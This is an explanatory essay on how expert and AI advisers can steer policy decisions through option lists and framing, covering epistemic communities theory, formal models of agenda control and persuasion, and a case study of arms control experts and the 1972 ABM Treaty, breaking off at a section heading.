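# How Expert Advice Steers Policy Without Seeking Power, and Whether AI Analysis Would Do the Same

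## What epistemic communities are and how they set agendas

An epistemic community is a network of experts who agree on how some part of the world works and what governments should do about it, and whose standing gives officials a reason to listen. Political scientists use the term to explain how experts can shape policy while officials keep the right to decide it.

Suppose a transport minister wants to relieve traffic on the main road into a city and asks an engineer for advice. The engineer offers three options: widen the road, build a bypass, or dig a tunnel. The minister reads the costings, asks some hard questions and picks the bypass. Nobody pressed or deceived the minister, who was free to pick either of the others. But the engineer's list did not include charging drivers at rush hour or running more buses, so the minister never considered them.

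The engineer is an adviser, which here means any person, computer model or AI system that supplies analysis to a decision-maker. The option set is the alternatives the decision-maker actually considers, rather than all that exist. Agenda-setting is influence over which problems get decided and which options officials consider. Framing means describing a problem or an option so that some features stand out, without changing the facts. An engineer who describes the problem as "too little road" makes building look like the answer, while "too many cars at eight in the morning" suggests charges and buses, and both descriptions are true. The minister has formal authority, the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over what gets decided. It is harder to say how much of that the engineer has, because the minister might have picked the bypass even from a list of ten options.

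The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote, "The definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." Peter Haas cites that line in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) but makes a more modest claim. He argues that experts can narrow the range of alternatives under consideration by explaining which ones are not viable, even though officials still make the choice.

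### Where the idea came from

The term "epistemic community" is older than Haas's article. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, traces it to the sociologist Burkart Holzner, who used it in 1968, and to earlier work on how scientists come to share a style of thought. John Ruggie, in *International responses to technology* (1975), brought it into the study of international politics. He borrowed the word "episteme" from the French philosopher Michel Foucault to mean a dominant way of looking at social reality. (Cross instead credits Ernst Haas, Ruggie's teacher and Peter Haas's father, with bringing the term into the field.) The version that became standard appeared in a 1992 special issue of the journal *International Organization*, whose contributors studied seven groups of experts and counted five as epistemic communities and two as closely related groups.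 Ruggie had used the term for a whole worldview and the social roles that grow up around it, while Peter Haas meant a particular set of people whom a researcher could list by name.

### The definition and its test

Haas defines an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain", with an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy in that domain requires. Its members have four things in common:

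1. principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field, and so about which policies would lead to which results
3. notions of validity, meaning their own agreed standards for weighing and accepting evidence
4. a common policy enterprise, a set of practices they direct at particular problems, presumably because they think people will be better off for it

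Haas says that economists as a whole do not qualify as an epistemic community, but a subgroup such as the Keynesians might, if its members worked steadily on concrete projects that followed from their views. Keynesians might, for example, share the conviction that governments ought to prevent mass unemployment (a value), the theory that slumps come from too little spending (a causal belief), a reliance on certain statistics and models (a standard of validity), and the job of getting budgets written accordingly (an enterprise).

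The first two features do most of the work when Haas separates these communities from the other groups that crowd around a policy.

| Group | Members share values | Members share causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Yes | Yes |
| Interest groups and social movements | Yes | No |
| Disciplines and professions | No | Yes |
| Legislators, bureaucratic agencies and bureaucratic coalitions | No | No |

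In his account, bureaucracies operate largely to preserve their missions and budgets. Members of an epistemic community may work inside a bureaucracy and use its leverage, but he expects them to behave differently from other bureaucrats because their values and causal beliefs matter more to them than their careers or what their superiors would like to hear.

He also proposes distinguishing an epistemic community from an interest group by its conduct. If members met anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs, they would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, quotes an earlier wording in which members would "retract their advice or suspend judgement".

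The test is clear in principle but hard to apply. The community's members judge whether an anomaly is serious by standards they set themselves, and Haas concedes that outsiders may accept that these standards exist without being able to apply them. Ernst Haas had also required that a community believe in reality tests from outside its own ranks. With only internal tests, an official who sees the experts keep their position cannot easily tell whether the evidence still supports it or they have become a lobby.

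### How advice becomes policy

Haas's causal sequence has three steps: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalization.

The process starts when officials face a problem whose consequences they can only partly estimate, or one where success depends on what other states do. Officials often don't notice how little they understand until there is a crisis. Haas thinks uncertainty matters politically as well as technically, because leaders who do not understand a problem cannot work out which policy would help them stay in office or who their allies would be. The usual procedures may also stop working.

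So officials ask experts for an interpretation of the problem, rather than for raw data or guesses about a rival's intentions. The experts explain what causes what, what each course of action would probably lead to, and which other issues it would affect. Officials may work out what their own interests are from this, which is a deeper kind of influence than helping them pursue interests they already had. Agenda-setting happens at this step. Haas draws on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, the habit organisations have of settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching through all of them. If the search is going to stop early, the result depends a good deal on who decides which options to consider.

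Institutionalization makes the influence last. Members take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, and their way of seeing the problem becomes the office's way of handling it. Such routines can strongly influence policy even when nobody is promoting them. Haas borrows an example from the organization theorists James March and Johan Olsen, in which Norway's oil ministry in the 1970s applied to offshore rigs the safety regulations it had earlier applied to oil tankers.

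Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*, describe this process in four stages. Experts come up with a new policy idea (innovation) and spread it from country to country (diffusion). Politics and institutions then determine which of the experts' goals are adopted, with the experts acting as catalysts (selection), and the idea survives mainly through institutions the experts helped create (persistence). Officials choose freely at the selection stage, but much of the framing is done by then. This fits a finding by the political scientist Kal Raustiala, cited in Cross's summary of the later literature, that epistemic communities are more persuasive when they try to influence the terms of the initial debate than when they try to influence the decision itself. Influence this early is also easy to miss, and Dunlop points out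 that a community's ideas may keep shaping policy long after its members have left.

The 1992 contributors acknowledged some limits to experts' influence. John Ikenberry, who studied the British and American economists behind the postwar economic settlement, found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from everyday politics. Haas accepts that an expert network's success still depends strongly on the distribution of power among states.

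Officials sometimes call in experts to justify a policy they already want, or to have someone to blame if it fails. Haas thinks these experts may still move policy towards goals the officials never had in mind. But Dunlop distinguishes communities that formed on their own among researchers from those that governments assembled for a purpose. Her examples include the Delors Committee, which European leaders appointed to work out how to achieve a monetary union they were already aiming for. If officials chose the goal before they appointed the experts, agreement between the two is weak evidence that the experts influenced the policy.

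### Consensus without a guarantee of truth

The experts do not have to be right for this sequence to occur. Haas writes that epistemic communities provide consensual knowledge, but "they do not necessarily generate truth". He studies their political influence, not the correctness of their advice. He has some hope that successive rounds of agreement may describe the world more accurately in the long run, but ministers have to make decisions well before then.

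This leaves room for honest error. If every member of a network learned the same methods and absorbed the same assumptions, their agreement will not expose a fault they all share. Haas grants that technical advice reflects some prior social conditioning, and denies only that all of it shares the same conditioning or that the distortion is permanent. One of his counterexamples is C. Everett Koop, the US Surgeon General, who opposed abortion on personal grounds but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical ones. The example shows that a professional can keep a conviction out of his advice when he knows he holds it. It is weaker evidence that he can do the same with assumptions nobody in the profession has noticed.

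### How Cross widened the idea

By 2013 most researchers were applying the concept to groups of scientists, one case at a time. Cross argued that this was too narrow, and that Haas had never meant to limit the concept in this way. Diplomats, judges, generals and religious leaders can form epistemic communities too. She cited the European Union's Military Committee, whose three-star generals and admirals told her in interviews that they had no trouble agreeing on joint advice because they had similar training and overlapping careers. Such groups may sit inside government, where they have easy access to decision-makers.

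Cross also ties expert influence less closely to crisis. She sees uncertainty as the normal condition of international politics, so experts are always at work, often through gradual shifts. She hypothesizes that more cohesive communities are stronger, and would measure cohesion by members' selection and training, the frequency and quality of their meetings, their professional norms and their common culture. She leaves this hypothesis for others to test, and offers more illustrations of it than evidence.

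Once the definition includes a committee of generals, it is hard to say which committees it excludes, and few researchers have drawn that line even with the original definition. Dunlop counted 638 articles, chapters and books citing Haas's 1992 introduction and found that authors seldom checked a group against his four features. Most used the term loosely, for any experts who advise on policy. Demortain (2017), in *Experts and the production of international policy knowledge*, doubts that "community" is even the right word, because people active between science and policy change roles and employers, and knowledge forms among officials and negotiators as well as researchers. Where a united community does appear, he suspects that the experts may have built it to look authoritative. In that case, its unity is a result of their politics and cannot be the cause of their influence.

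### Three kinds of adviser

Analysis steers policy when it systematically affects what officials decide, whether or not anyone intends it to. The engineer's list steered the minister away from buses if, across many such cases, a fuller list would have led to different choices. This definition doesn't explain why the list was short, and at least three kinds of engineer could have written it.

One adviser wants power. Large construction projects bring her department staff and money, so she leaves out options that would shrink it. This is power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep control over resources or people, as an end or as a means to other ends. Another adviser has a policy aim. He believes that good roads make a region prosper and would recommend them even if his department gained nothing. The last adviser has no aim. She filled in a standard template that has rows for construction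 projects but none for fares or charges, and she would gladly have costed buses if the minister had asked. Her analysis still has a skew, a consistent tendency to favour, omit or downgrade certain problems, groups or options, and the minister receives the same three options from each adviser.

Haas's experts have a policy aim, which he includes in his definition as their principled beliefs and common enterprise. Critics have questioned how pure that aim is. Ronald Krebs, whom Cross cites, suspects that some members are pursuing their own personal or professional interests. Even when members are sincere, pursuing a policy can be hard to separate from seeking power, because a community that tries to win posts for its members in order to advance a policy is seeking power as a means. Still, unlike the engineer with the template, the typical member of an epistemic community wants a particular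 outcome and works for it.

For that reason, the record of epistemic communities cannot by itself show whether an adviser without aims would also steer decisions, or whether such steering would count as power. Part of Haas's mechanism depends on the official, who is uncertain, short of time and inclined to stop searching once an acceptable option turns up. The adviser's motives don't affect that part. Trust need not depend on them either. Haas (2001), in *Policy Knowledge*, calls a reputation for impartial expertise these communities' major power resource, and an adviser with no stake in the result could earn that reputation at least as easily. The rest of the mechanism depends on the experts, who persuade, build coalitions, take up posts and keep at it for years because they want something. When committed experts prevailed, they had both supplied a short list of options and campaigned for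 years, so the outcome alone cannot show how much the list would have influenced the decision without the campaign.

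## Formal models of how advice and option lists move decisions

Mathematical models can separate the effect of advice and option lists from the effect of political campaigning. In a model, the adviser can do only what the modeller allows, such as fixing the order of votes or choosing which test to run. Nobody lobbies, builds coalitions or takes up a post. If the decision still changes, the list or the advice must have changed it. Most modellers also have to assume what the adviser wants, but some results depend on that assumption much less than others.

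### The order of votes

Suppose a committee of three has to choose between bus lanes, a rush-hour charge and a tunnel, and its members rank them like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Bus lanes | Charge | Tunnel |
| Member 2 | Tunnel | Bus lanes | Charge |
| Member 3 | Charge | Tunnel | Bus lanes |

Two of the three prefer bus lanes to the charge, two prefer the charge to the tunnel, and two prefer the tunnel to bus lanes, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the remaining one, which always wins. If it starts with bus lanes against the charge, bus lanes win and then lose to the tunnel. If it starts with the charge against the tunnel, the charge wins and then loses to bus lanes.

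A chair who wants this committee to choose the tunnel only has to put it last. A clerk who always lists options alphabetically also puts it last, so the committee chooses the tunnel even though the clerk doesn't care which option wins.

Members who think ahead can change the result. Member 1 sees that bus lanes, his favourite, would lose to the tunnel, which he likes least, in the second round. So he votes for the charge in the first round, and the charge then beats the tunnel. The order of the votes still determines the winner, and a chair who expected members to vote this way could change the order to get the result he wanted.

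McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that circles of majority preference are normal once options differ in two or more respects, such as how much to spend and where to spend it. He assumed that each voter has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies closer to it. Usually no point can survive a vote against every other point, and when none can, a chain of majority votes leads from any starting point to any other. Someone who controls the agenda could, in principle, get the committee to approve anything. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved much the same under weaker assumptions about preferences, and noted that the chain can end at an outcome that every voter likes less than some available alternative.

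To illustrate that last result, suppose three districts must split a budget of 100 million, and each cares only about its own share.

| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 30 | 30 | |
| First proposal | 0 | 35 | 35 | Districts 2 and 3 |
| Second proposal | 10 | 36 | 0 | Districts 1 and 2 |
| Third proposal | 11 | 0 | 1 | Districts 1 and 3 |

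Each proposal beats the one before it by two votes to one. At the end, all three districts are worse off than when they started, and 88 million is unspent.

Real committees seldom make such foolish decisions, and *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains why. For an agenda setter to manipulate the outcome, they have to know everyone's preferences. Voters have to support proposals that are only barely better for them, as District 3 does when it votes for a single million, and ignore where the series of votes is heading. Moving the outcome away from the centre of opinion can also take an agenda that is impractically long or swings wildly from side to side, and it gets harder the closer the voters are to having a clear centre.

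Parliamentary procedure in Britain and America sets a simpler limit. The status quo normally enters the voting last, so any proposal that survives the earlier votes must still beat it. The third proposal in the table would fail, losing to the starting point by three votes to none.

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), which grew partly out of a real committee decision, concludes that it appears possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone within a range of circumstances, but that nobody yet knew how wide that range was.

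### A single proposal, take it or leave it

Feld and colleagues point out that when the status quo comes last, the agenda setter can do no better than offer their favourite among the options that beat it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) had already analysed this situation in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They had in mind American towns where a school board or public agency proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. If residents vote no, the town gets a fallback budget set by law, which might be last year's figure or zero.

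Suppose the decisive voter wants to spend 5, the proposer wants to spend 10, and both dislike a budget more the further it is from their ideal. If the fallback is 1, which is 4 below the voter's ideal, she will accept anything up to 4 above it. The proposer asks for 9 and gets it, since these models assume that an indifferent voter says yes.

| Fallback budget | Budgets the voter would accept | What the proposer gets |
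|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 to 7 | 7, by leaving the fallback in place |

So a bad fallback gives the proposer more influence. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters may do better if the agency can raise some tax without their approval. In the table, letting the agency levy 4 on its own authority lowers the final budget from 9 to 6, closer to the 5 the voter wanted. They also warn that "zero-base" budgeting, a proposal that every programme justify its whole budget afresh, could strengthen the agencies it was meant to discipline, because legislators who can't let a programme lapse would be choosing between the agency's figure and nothing.

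The result depends on the proposer's monopoly over what goes on the ballot. If anyone else could propose 5, it would beat 9. An adviser usually has no such legal monopoly, since a minister can always ask for another option, so the model fits advice only to the extent that ministers don't ask for one.

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer wants the largest budget voters will pass, but not that he is greedy. Their typical proposer is a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that schooling matters more than voters think it does. They also show that their results change little if he wants a limited budget that is still larger than other people want.

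A proposer with no aim would still affect the outcome, because the middle column of the table doesn't depend on what the proposer wants, though the last column does. Suppose a template arbitrarily sets the proposal at 8 in every town. Voters approve it where the fallback is 1 and reject it where the fallback is 4. When the fallback is poor, voters approve more mistaken proposals, whoever makes them. This matters for the experts Haas described, because officials tend to call on them when a crisis has made the status quo unattractive.

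### Advice from someone with a known stake

The voters in those models know what each option would mean for them, but an official often lacks this knowledge and the adviser has it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much an adviser will reveal when she and the person she advises both know that they want slightly different things.

Suppose an official must decide how much to spend on flood defences, on a scale from 0 to 100. The adviser knows the right figure, but the official knows only that every figure is equally likely to be right. The official wants to spend exactly the right amount, while the adviser always wants to spend 10 more than that. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the official cannot check it.

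The adviser cannot just report the figure. If the official believed her, she would add 10. The official, knowing this, would subtract 10, so she would add 20, and so on until her reports carried no information. Crawford and Sobel proved that she can still communicate, but only by saying which of several ranges the figure falls in. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the solution for this case. The adviser says "low" if the figure is below 30 and "high" if it is above 30. The official then spends the midpoint of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high".

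The cut-off has to be at 30 because the adviser is equally happy to say "low" or "high" there. If the right figure is 30, she would like 40, which is 25 away from both 15 and 65. At 29 she prefers to say "low" and at 31 "high", so she has no reason to lie in either case. If the gap between her wishes and the official's shrinks to 5, the same calculation allows three ranges, with cut-offs at about 13 and 47. If the gap grows to 25 or more, she can convey nothing, and the official spends 50 whatever she says.

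Even biased advice helps the official here. The official's typical error (the root mean square) is about 29 points without advice and about 18 with the two words. The official spends 15 in 30% of cases and 65 in the other 70%, which averages 50, the same as the average of the right figures, so the adviser's bias doesn't raise average spending. The bias also hurts the adviser, who would be better off if she could commit to reporting the true figure every time.

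So when the official knows about the adviser's stake, he learns less from her, but the average decision does not move in her direction. A stake he doesn't know about is more dangerous. If he wrongly thought the adviser wanted what he wanted, he would take her figures at face value, she would report 10 too many, and spending would be almost 10 too high on average.

A forecasting template could overstate every figure by 10 without anyone having designed it to. An official who knows about the error can subtract 10 and lose nothing, because the error stays at 10 when he corrects for it, whereas a self-interested adviser could respond by adding 20. If he doesn't know, he overspends by 10 every time, much as if such an adviser had deceived him. An adviser without aims is therefore easier to correct than a self-interested one, but only after someone has found the error. Even then, subtraction can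 correct a wrong number but can't supply an option that nobody listed.

### Investigations designed to persuade

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser can say anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) assumes that she cannot lie, and finds that she may still be able to change the decision a great deal.

"Bayesian Persuasion" uses a prosecutor and a judge as its main example. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result, whatever it is, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

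If he runs no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect one, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt for three out of seven innocent defendants. For 100 defendants, it works out like this:

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
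| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the result points to guilt, the judge knows that 30 of the 60 defendants in that column are guilty. A probability of one half is just enough for her to convict. The conviction rate rises from 30% to 60%, although she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and nobody has told her anything false.

The prosecutor's trick leaves the judge's belief in guilt accurate on average. Her belief is 50% in 60 cases and zero in 40, which averages 30%, the true figure. The prosecutor gains because she convicts once her belief reaches 50%. He groups as many innocent defendants with the guilty as he can while keeping the group at that threshold, and he loses nothing by clearing the rest, since she would have acquitted them anyway. The investigation doesn't reduce the number of mistakes she makes. She would make 30 by acquitting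 everyone, and she still makes 30, but they are now wrongful convictions instead of wrongful acquittals.

The size of the effect depends on that threshold. If the judge insisted on being 90% sure of guilt, the prosecutor could get only about three innocent defendants convicted along with the 30 guilty ones. An official who demands strong evidence before departing from the default is therefore much harder to steer in this way than one who acts on the balance of probabilities.

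Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the same reasoning to a lobby group that chooses which studies to fund and publishes all of them honestly. The group's choice of what to study can steer a politician even if the politician can check every study.

The adviser's aim matters a lot in this model, because slightly more false positives than the best design allows would leave the judge convicting nobody. Suppose a prosecutor has no particular aim and uses the test the laboratory has always used. If the test wrongly flags 20 of the 70 innocent defendants, a positive result makes the judge 60% sure of guilt, and she convicts 50 people. If it wrongly flags 35, she is only 46% sure and convicts nobody. The choice of test still changes the verdicts, but the direction of the change depends on the laboratory's habits, and the test would match the one a determined prosecutor would choose only by luck.

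### Who knows more

In practice the judge or minister could investigate for herself. Aghion and Tirole (1997) built their model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* around how often she will. In the model, a superior has formal authority to choose a project. A subordinate investigates the options and recommends one, and the superior also investigates them as far as her time allows.

The superior learns what she needs to know with probability *E*, and the subordinate does with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best and ignores his recommendation. If only he is informed, she approves what he recommends. At least one of the possible projects would be a disaster and she can't tell which, but his favourite is at least tolerable to her, so approving it is safer than guessing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The subordinate's choice therefore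 prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

If a busy minister informs herself on 20% of questions and her adviser informs himself on 70%, he has real authority over 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of decisions and she has it over 20%. If she had time to inform herself on 60% of questions, his share would fall to 28%, though her formal authority would be the same.

An adviser who gets his way in 56% of decisions may change far fewer of them. Suppose his favourite project is also the one the minister would have picked three times out of four. Then he changes the outcome in a quarter of the 56%, or 14% of all decisions. In the rest of the 56%, or 42% of all decisions, he decides but she would have made the same choice. Counting how often ministers follow advice would give 56% and overstate the steering fourfold.

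The model also explains why a sensible minister might accept this. If she checks everything, the adviser knows she will often overrule him and puts in less work, so she may get better projects by checking less. Most ministers also face three conditions that, according to Aghion and Tirole, move real authority downwards: too many responsibilities, urgent deadlines, and several superiors who must agree before they can intervene.

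Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has a stake, which may be career prospects, perks or just a project that is less trouble to run. Their model as written requires this, because gathering information takes effort and he would do nothing if no project benefited him. That doesn't apply to a computer model whose running costs someone else pays. But authority still shifts when the minister approves what she can't evaluate, and she would do that for any source she believed to be better informed and broadly on her side. Lacking a stake also removes one danger, since Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from his superior's will keep information from her so that she stays too ignorant to overrule him.

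### An adviser with no aim

None of those papers assumes an adviser who wants nothing. The following illustration does, with invented numbers. Suppose 100 public agencies each face a similar decision, and each relies on an adviser who has a 30% chance of leaving out a particular option, such as the rush-hour charge. The advisers gain nothing from the omission and would add the option if anyone asked.

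If each agency has its own adviser and the advisers err independently, about 30 of the 100 agencies will not see the option. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6, so the number will nearly always fall between 20 and 40. If all 100 agencies use the same adviser and get the same list, there is a 30% chance that all of them miss the option and a 70% chance that none does. The average is still 30, but the standard deviation is now about 46.

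Separate advisers may also make some of the same mistakes, for instance because they trained at the same school. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide.

| Correlation between advisers' omissions | Average number of agencies missing the option | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 33 |
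| 1 | 30 | 46 |

A correlation of only 0.1 would be hard to notice in any pair of advisers, but it more than triples the spread. It is therefore worth measuring whether different AI systems leave out the same things.

The spread matters because agencies learn from each other. With independent advisers, about 70 agencies have the charge on their lists, some of them will probably try it, and the other 30 can find out that it exists. When a shared adviser leaves it out, no agency can learn of it from another. Second opinions also stop helping when advisers share a source. An official who consults two independent advisers has a 9% chance of missing the option (0.3 × 0.3), and one who consults ten has a chance of about six in a million. If all ten draw on the same source, the chance is still 30%, and their agreement will probably make the official more confident that the list is complete.

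Correlated error is a different fault from skew. An adviser is skewed if she leaves out some kinds of option more often than others. One who omits charges 30% of the time and road-building 2% of the time is skewed against charges, even if only one agency uses her. Errors are correlated when omissions happen together. A shared adviser who omits every kind of option equally often isn't skewed, but she can still remove one option from 100 lists on the same day.

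The remedies differ too. To correct a skew, someone has to find it and change the template or the training. Hiring more advisers with the same skew won't help. Independent advisers are a good protection against correlated error, but they have to reach their answers independently, which is harder to arrange than having reports written by different advisers.

### What determines the size of the effect

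A missing option changes a decision only if the official would have chosen it. If 10% of the agencies would have picked the charge had they seen it, an omission rate of 30% changes three decisions in 100 on average. If 80% would have picked it, the same omission rate changes 24. Estimating the effect of omissions therefore requires knowing both how often advisers leave an option out and how often officials would have chosen it. The second rate is harder to measure because it concerns choices that officials never faced.

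The other models have the same gap. The proposer's gain depends on how bad the fallback is, the prosecutor's on how sure the judge wants to be, and the subordinate's on how much the minister finds out for herself. Each model proves that steering can happen when those quantities take certain values, but not which values are common in government, so the models cannot show whether advice typically changes one decision in 100 or one in three.

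These models may also miss some steering entirely. They assume that the judge and the official draw exactly the right conclusion from whatever they learn, and that the voters know what they want, so framing can't affect any of them. They would treat "too little road" and "too many cars at eight in the morning" as the same news if the traffic counts behind both were the same. Only experiments can show whether real officials are like that.

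Researchers can check at least one of the models against records. Romer and Rosenthal noted that an Oregon school district could raise a certain sum each year without a vote, under a formula that went back to the district's finances in 1916. If voters rejected the proposed budget, some districts could therefore fall back on a decent sum, while others had little or nothing. If voters simply get what the median voter wants, a district's finances in 1916 should not affect what its schools spend today through this formula. If the take-it-or-leave-it model is right, districts with the lowest fallback should spend the most, other things being equal.

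## Case study of nuclear arms control experts and the ABM Treaty

Expert advice rarely leaves records as tidy as Oregon's school budgets, so political scientists often test claims about experts by reconstructing a single case. They try to establish who held an idea before officials did, when officials took it up and from whom, and what officials would probably have done without it. They can settle much of this from dates and documents, but judging what officials would have done always involves guesswork, because nobody can rerun the case without the experts.

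Emanuel Adler, who set out the four stages of expert influence with Haas, applied this approach to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to defend their whole territories against nuclear missiles. The treaty needs explaining because governments seldom promise to leave their citizens undefended, and in the 1960s each of these governments was developing missiles to shoot down the other's. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argues that a group of American experts worked out the reasoning behind the treaty, that the US government chose this reasoning as the basis for negotiations, and that the reasoning then spread to the Soviet Union.

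### From bomber bases to arms control

Adler's account starts at RAND, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In the early 1950s the Air Force wanted advice on where to put its overseas bomber bases. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician and logician at RAND, shifted the question from cost to vulnerability by asking how many bombers would survive a surprise attack. Bases near the Soviet Union shortened the flight to Soviet targets, but they were also easy for Soviet bombers to reach. His work led to two reports, one on bomber vulnerability and one on missile vulnerability. The historian Fred Kaplan, whom Adler quotes, wrote that vulnerability became a "virtual obsession" among strategic analysts. This was framing, because an analyst who counts surviving bombers will consider shelters and warning systems that one who counts dollars per mission might leave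 out.

By the late 1950s a network of economists, physicists and other scholars at Harvard and MIT was working on similar problems. Many of the physicists had built weapons in wartime laboratories. In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control, and an enlarged edition of 20,000 copies sold out. The strategist Colin Gray dates modern arms control theory to 1958–60, before the decisions Adler wants to explain, so the order of events at least fits Adler's account.

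### Why defences looked dangerous

The economist Thomas Schelling supplied much of the theory. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he fears the other is about to. Schelling thought two nuclear powers could end up in the same position. Both would lose from a war neither wanted, so even enemies share an interest in making it safe not to strike first.

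An example with invented numbers shows why this made missile defences look dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other side's. The victim could still fire 100 back, enough to ruin the attacker's cities. Now suppose each side builds defences around its cities that can stop 100 missiles. These defences would most help the side that attacked first, because they could stop the victim's remaining 100 missiles but would make little difference against an attack by all 1,000.

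In a crisis, a leader who fears an attack must choose between waiting and striking first. If an attack would do 100 units of damage to his country and retaliation would do 90, striking first reduces the expected damage only if he is more than 90% sure that an attack is coming. If imperfect defences cut the damage from retaliation to 30, that threshold falls to 30%. His opponent can make the same calculation, and so has another reason to strike first.

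Defences also encourage both sides to build more missiles. If each side can stop 100 warheads, the other needs 200 missiles to survive an attack in order to get 100 warheads through. If only one in ten survives, that takes 2,000 missiles, 1,000 more than it would need without the defence.

American scientists arguing against ABM systems in 1964 told Soviet colleagues that the systems would fail against a determined opponent and would stimulate an arms race, according to *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989). Both claims can be true if each side plans for the worst and builds missiles to beat a defence that would have failed anyway. The worry that defences would make a first strike more tempting in a crisis is harder to reconcile with the claim that they would fail, because only a leader who trusted his own defences would be more tempted.

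### The options this ruled out

Schelling's reasoning counted against two rival policies. One was general disarmament. When each side has 1,000 missiles, a government gains very little by secretly keeping 20 more, but if everyone else has none, 20 could decide a war. The other was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, which William Borden had advocated in a 1946 book. That required the ability to destroy Soviet weapons and protect American cities, and Schelling's argument implied that both abilities would make the Soviet Union quicker to fire. According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, most senior officers found this "odd" because it seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even aim at Soviet forces.

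This left a fairly short list of measures that kept each side's ability to retaliate secure. In 1969 Schelling told Congress that vulnerability had become the main criterion for both choosing weapons and designing arms agreements. He dismissed the disarmament talk of the early 1960s as "fantasy and pretense".

In a 1961 collection on arms control, Saville Davis wrote that American leaders had for years claimed to support disarmament without wanting it. If so, the experts removed an option that had little chance of being adopted. Preparing to win a nuclear war had powerful supporters, so any influence the experts had over that option mattered more. But even there their victory was incomplete if, as the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long have argued, many American policymakers never stopped seeking a nuclear advantage.

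### A coalition of factions

Adler describes the community as several factions that found common ground against shared rivals. It included economists who treated strategy as a formal problem, physicists who had come to doubt the weapons they once built, and scientists who still hoped for disarmament but accepted arms control as a temporary measure. They did not share all the values that Haas's definition requires, and Adler uses them to ask how much coherence a community needs.

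Arms control experts were divided over missile defence. Defending missile silos, rather than cities, would leave more missiles for retaliation and make a surprise attack less attractive. Wohlstetter, whose studies had started the discussion of vulnerability, supported an American plan to defend silos in 1969. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, co-edited a book against it. Herman Kahn, formerly of RAND, complained that about 90% of the scientists who spoke publicly on defence opposed ABM systems. Nearly everyone in the community worried about vulnerability, so that concern alone can't explain the treaty. The treaty also depended on a judgement about what a real system would do and how Moscow would respond.

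### Experts in office

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, President Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. One member, Wiesner, had just directed the staff of a government study of civil and military defence. He wrote that its conclusions convinced him that protecting Americans in a global nuclear war was not feasible. Eisenhower needed little persuading, and once said of nuclear war that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

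More members of the network joined the government when John F. Kennedy became president in 1961. Wiesner became Kennedy's science adviser, McGeorge Bundy left Harvard to run the National Security Council staff, and several RAND economists joined the Pentagon under the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Kennedy also created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. McNamara came to blame the arms race on an "action-reaction phenomenon" in which each side built weapons in response to the other's, and he opposed a large missile defence.

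This is roughly what Haas means by institutionalization, but it didn't settle whether the United States would build a missile defence. In January 1967 McNamara brought the past and present White House science advisers and Pentagon research chiefs to see President Johnson. They all advised against building a defence against a Soviet attack. But Congress and the military chiefs wanted a system, and that September McNamara himself announced a smaller one, Sentinel, which he justified mainly as protection against China. It was to have 15 sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii. The experts may have kept the system small, but they could not stop it, even though they had access to the president, agreed with one another and had a sympathetic defence secretary.

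### Persuading Moscow

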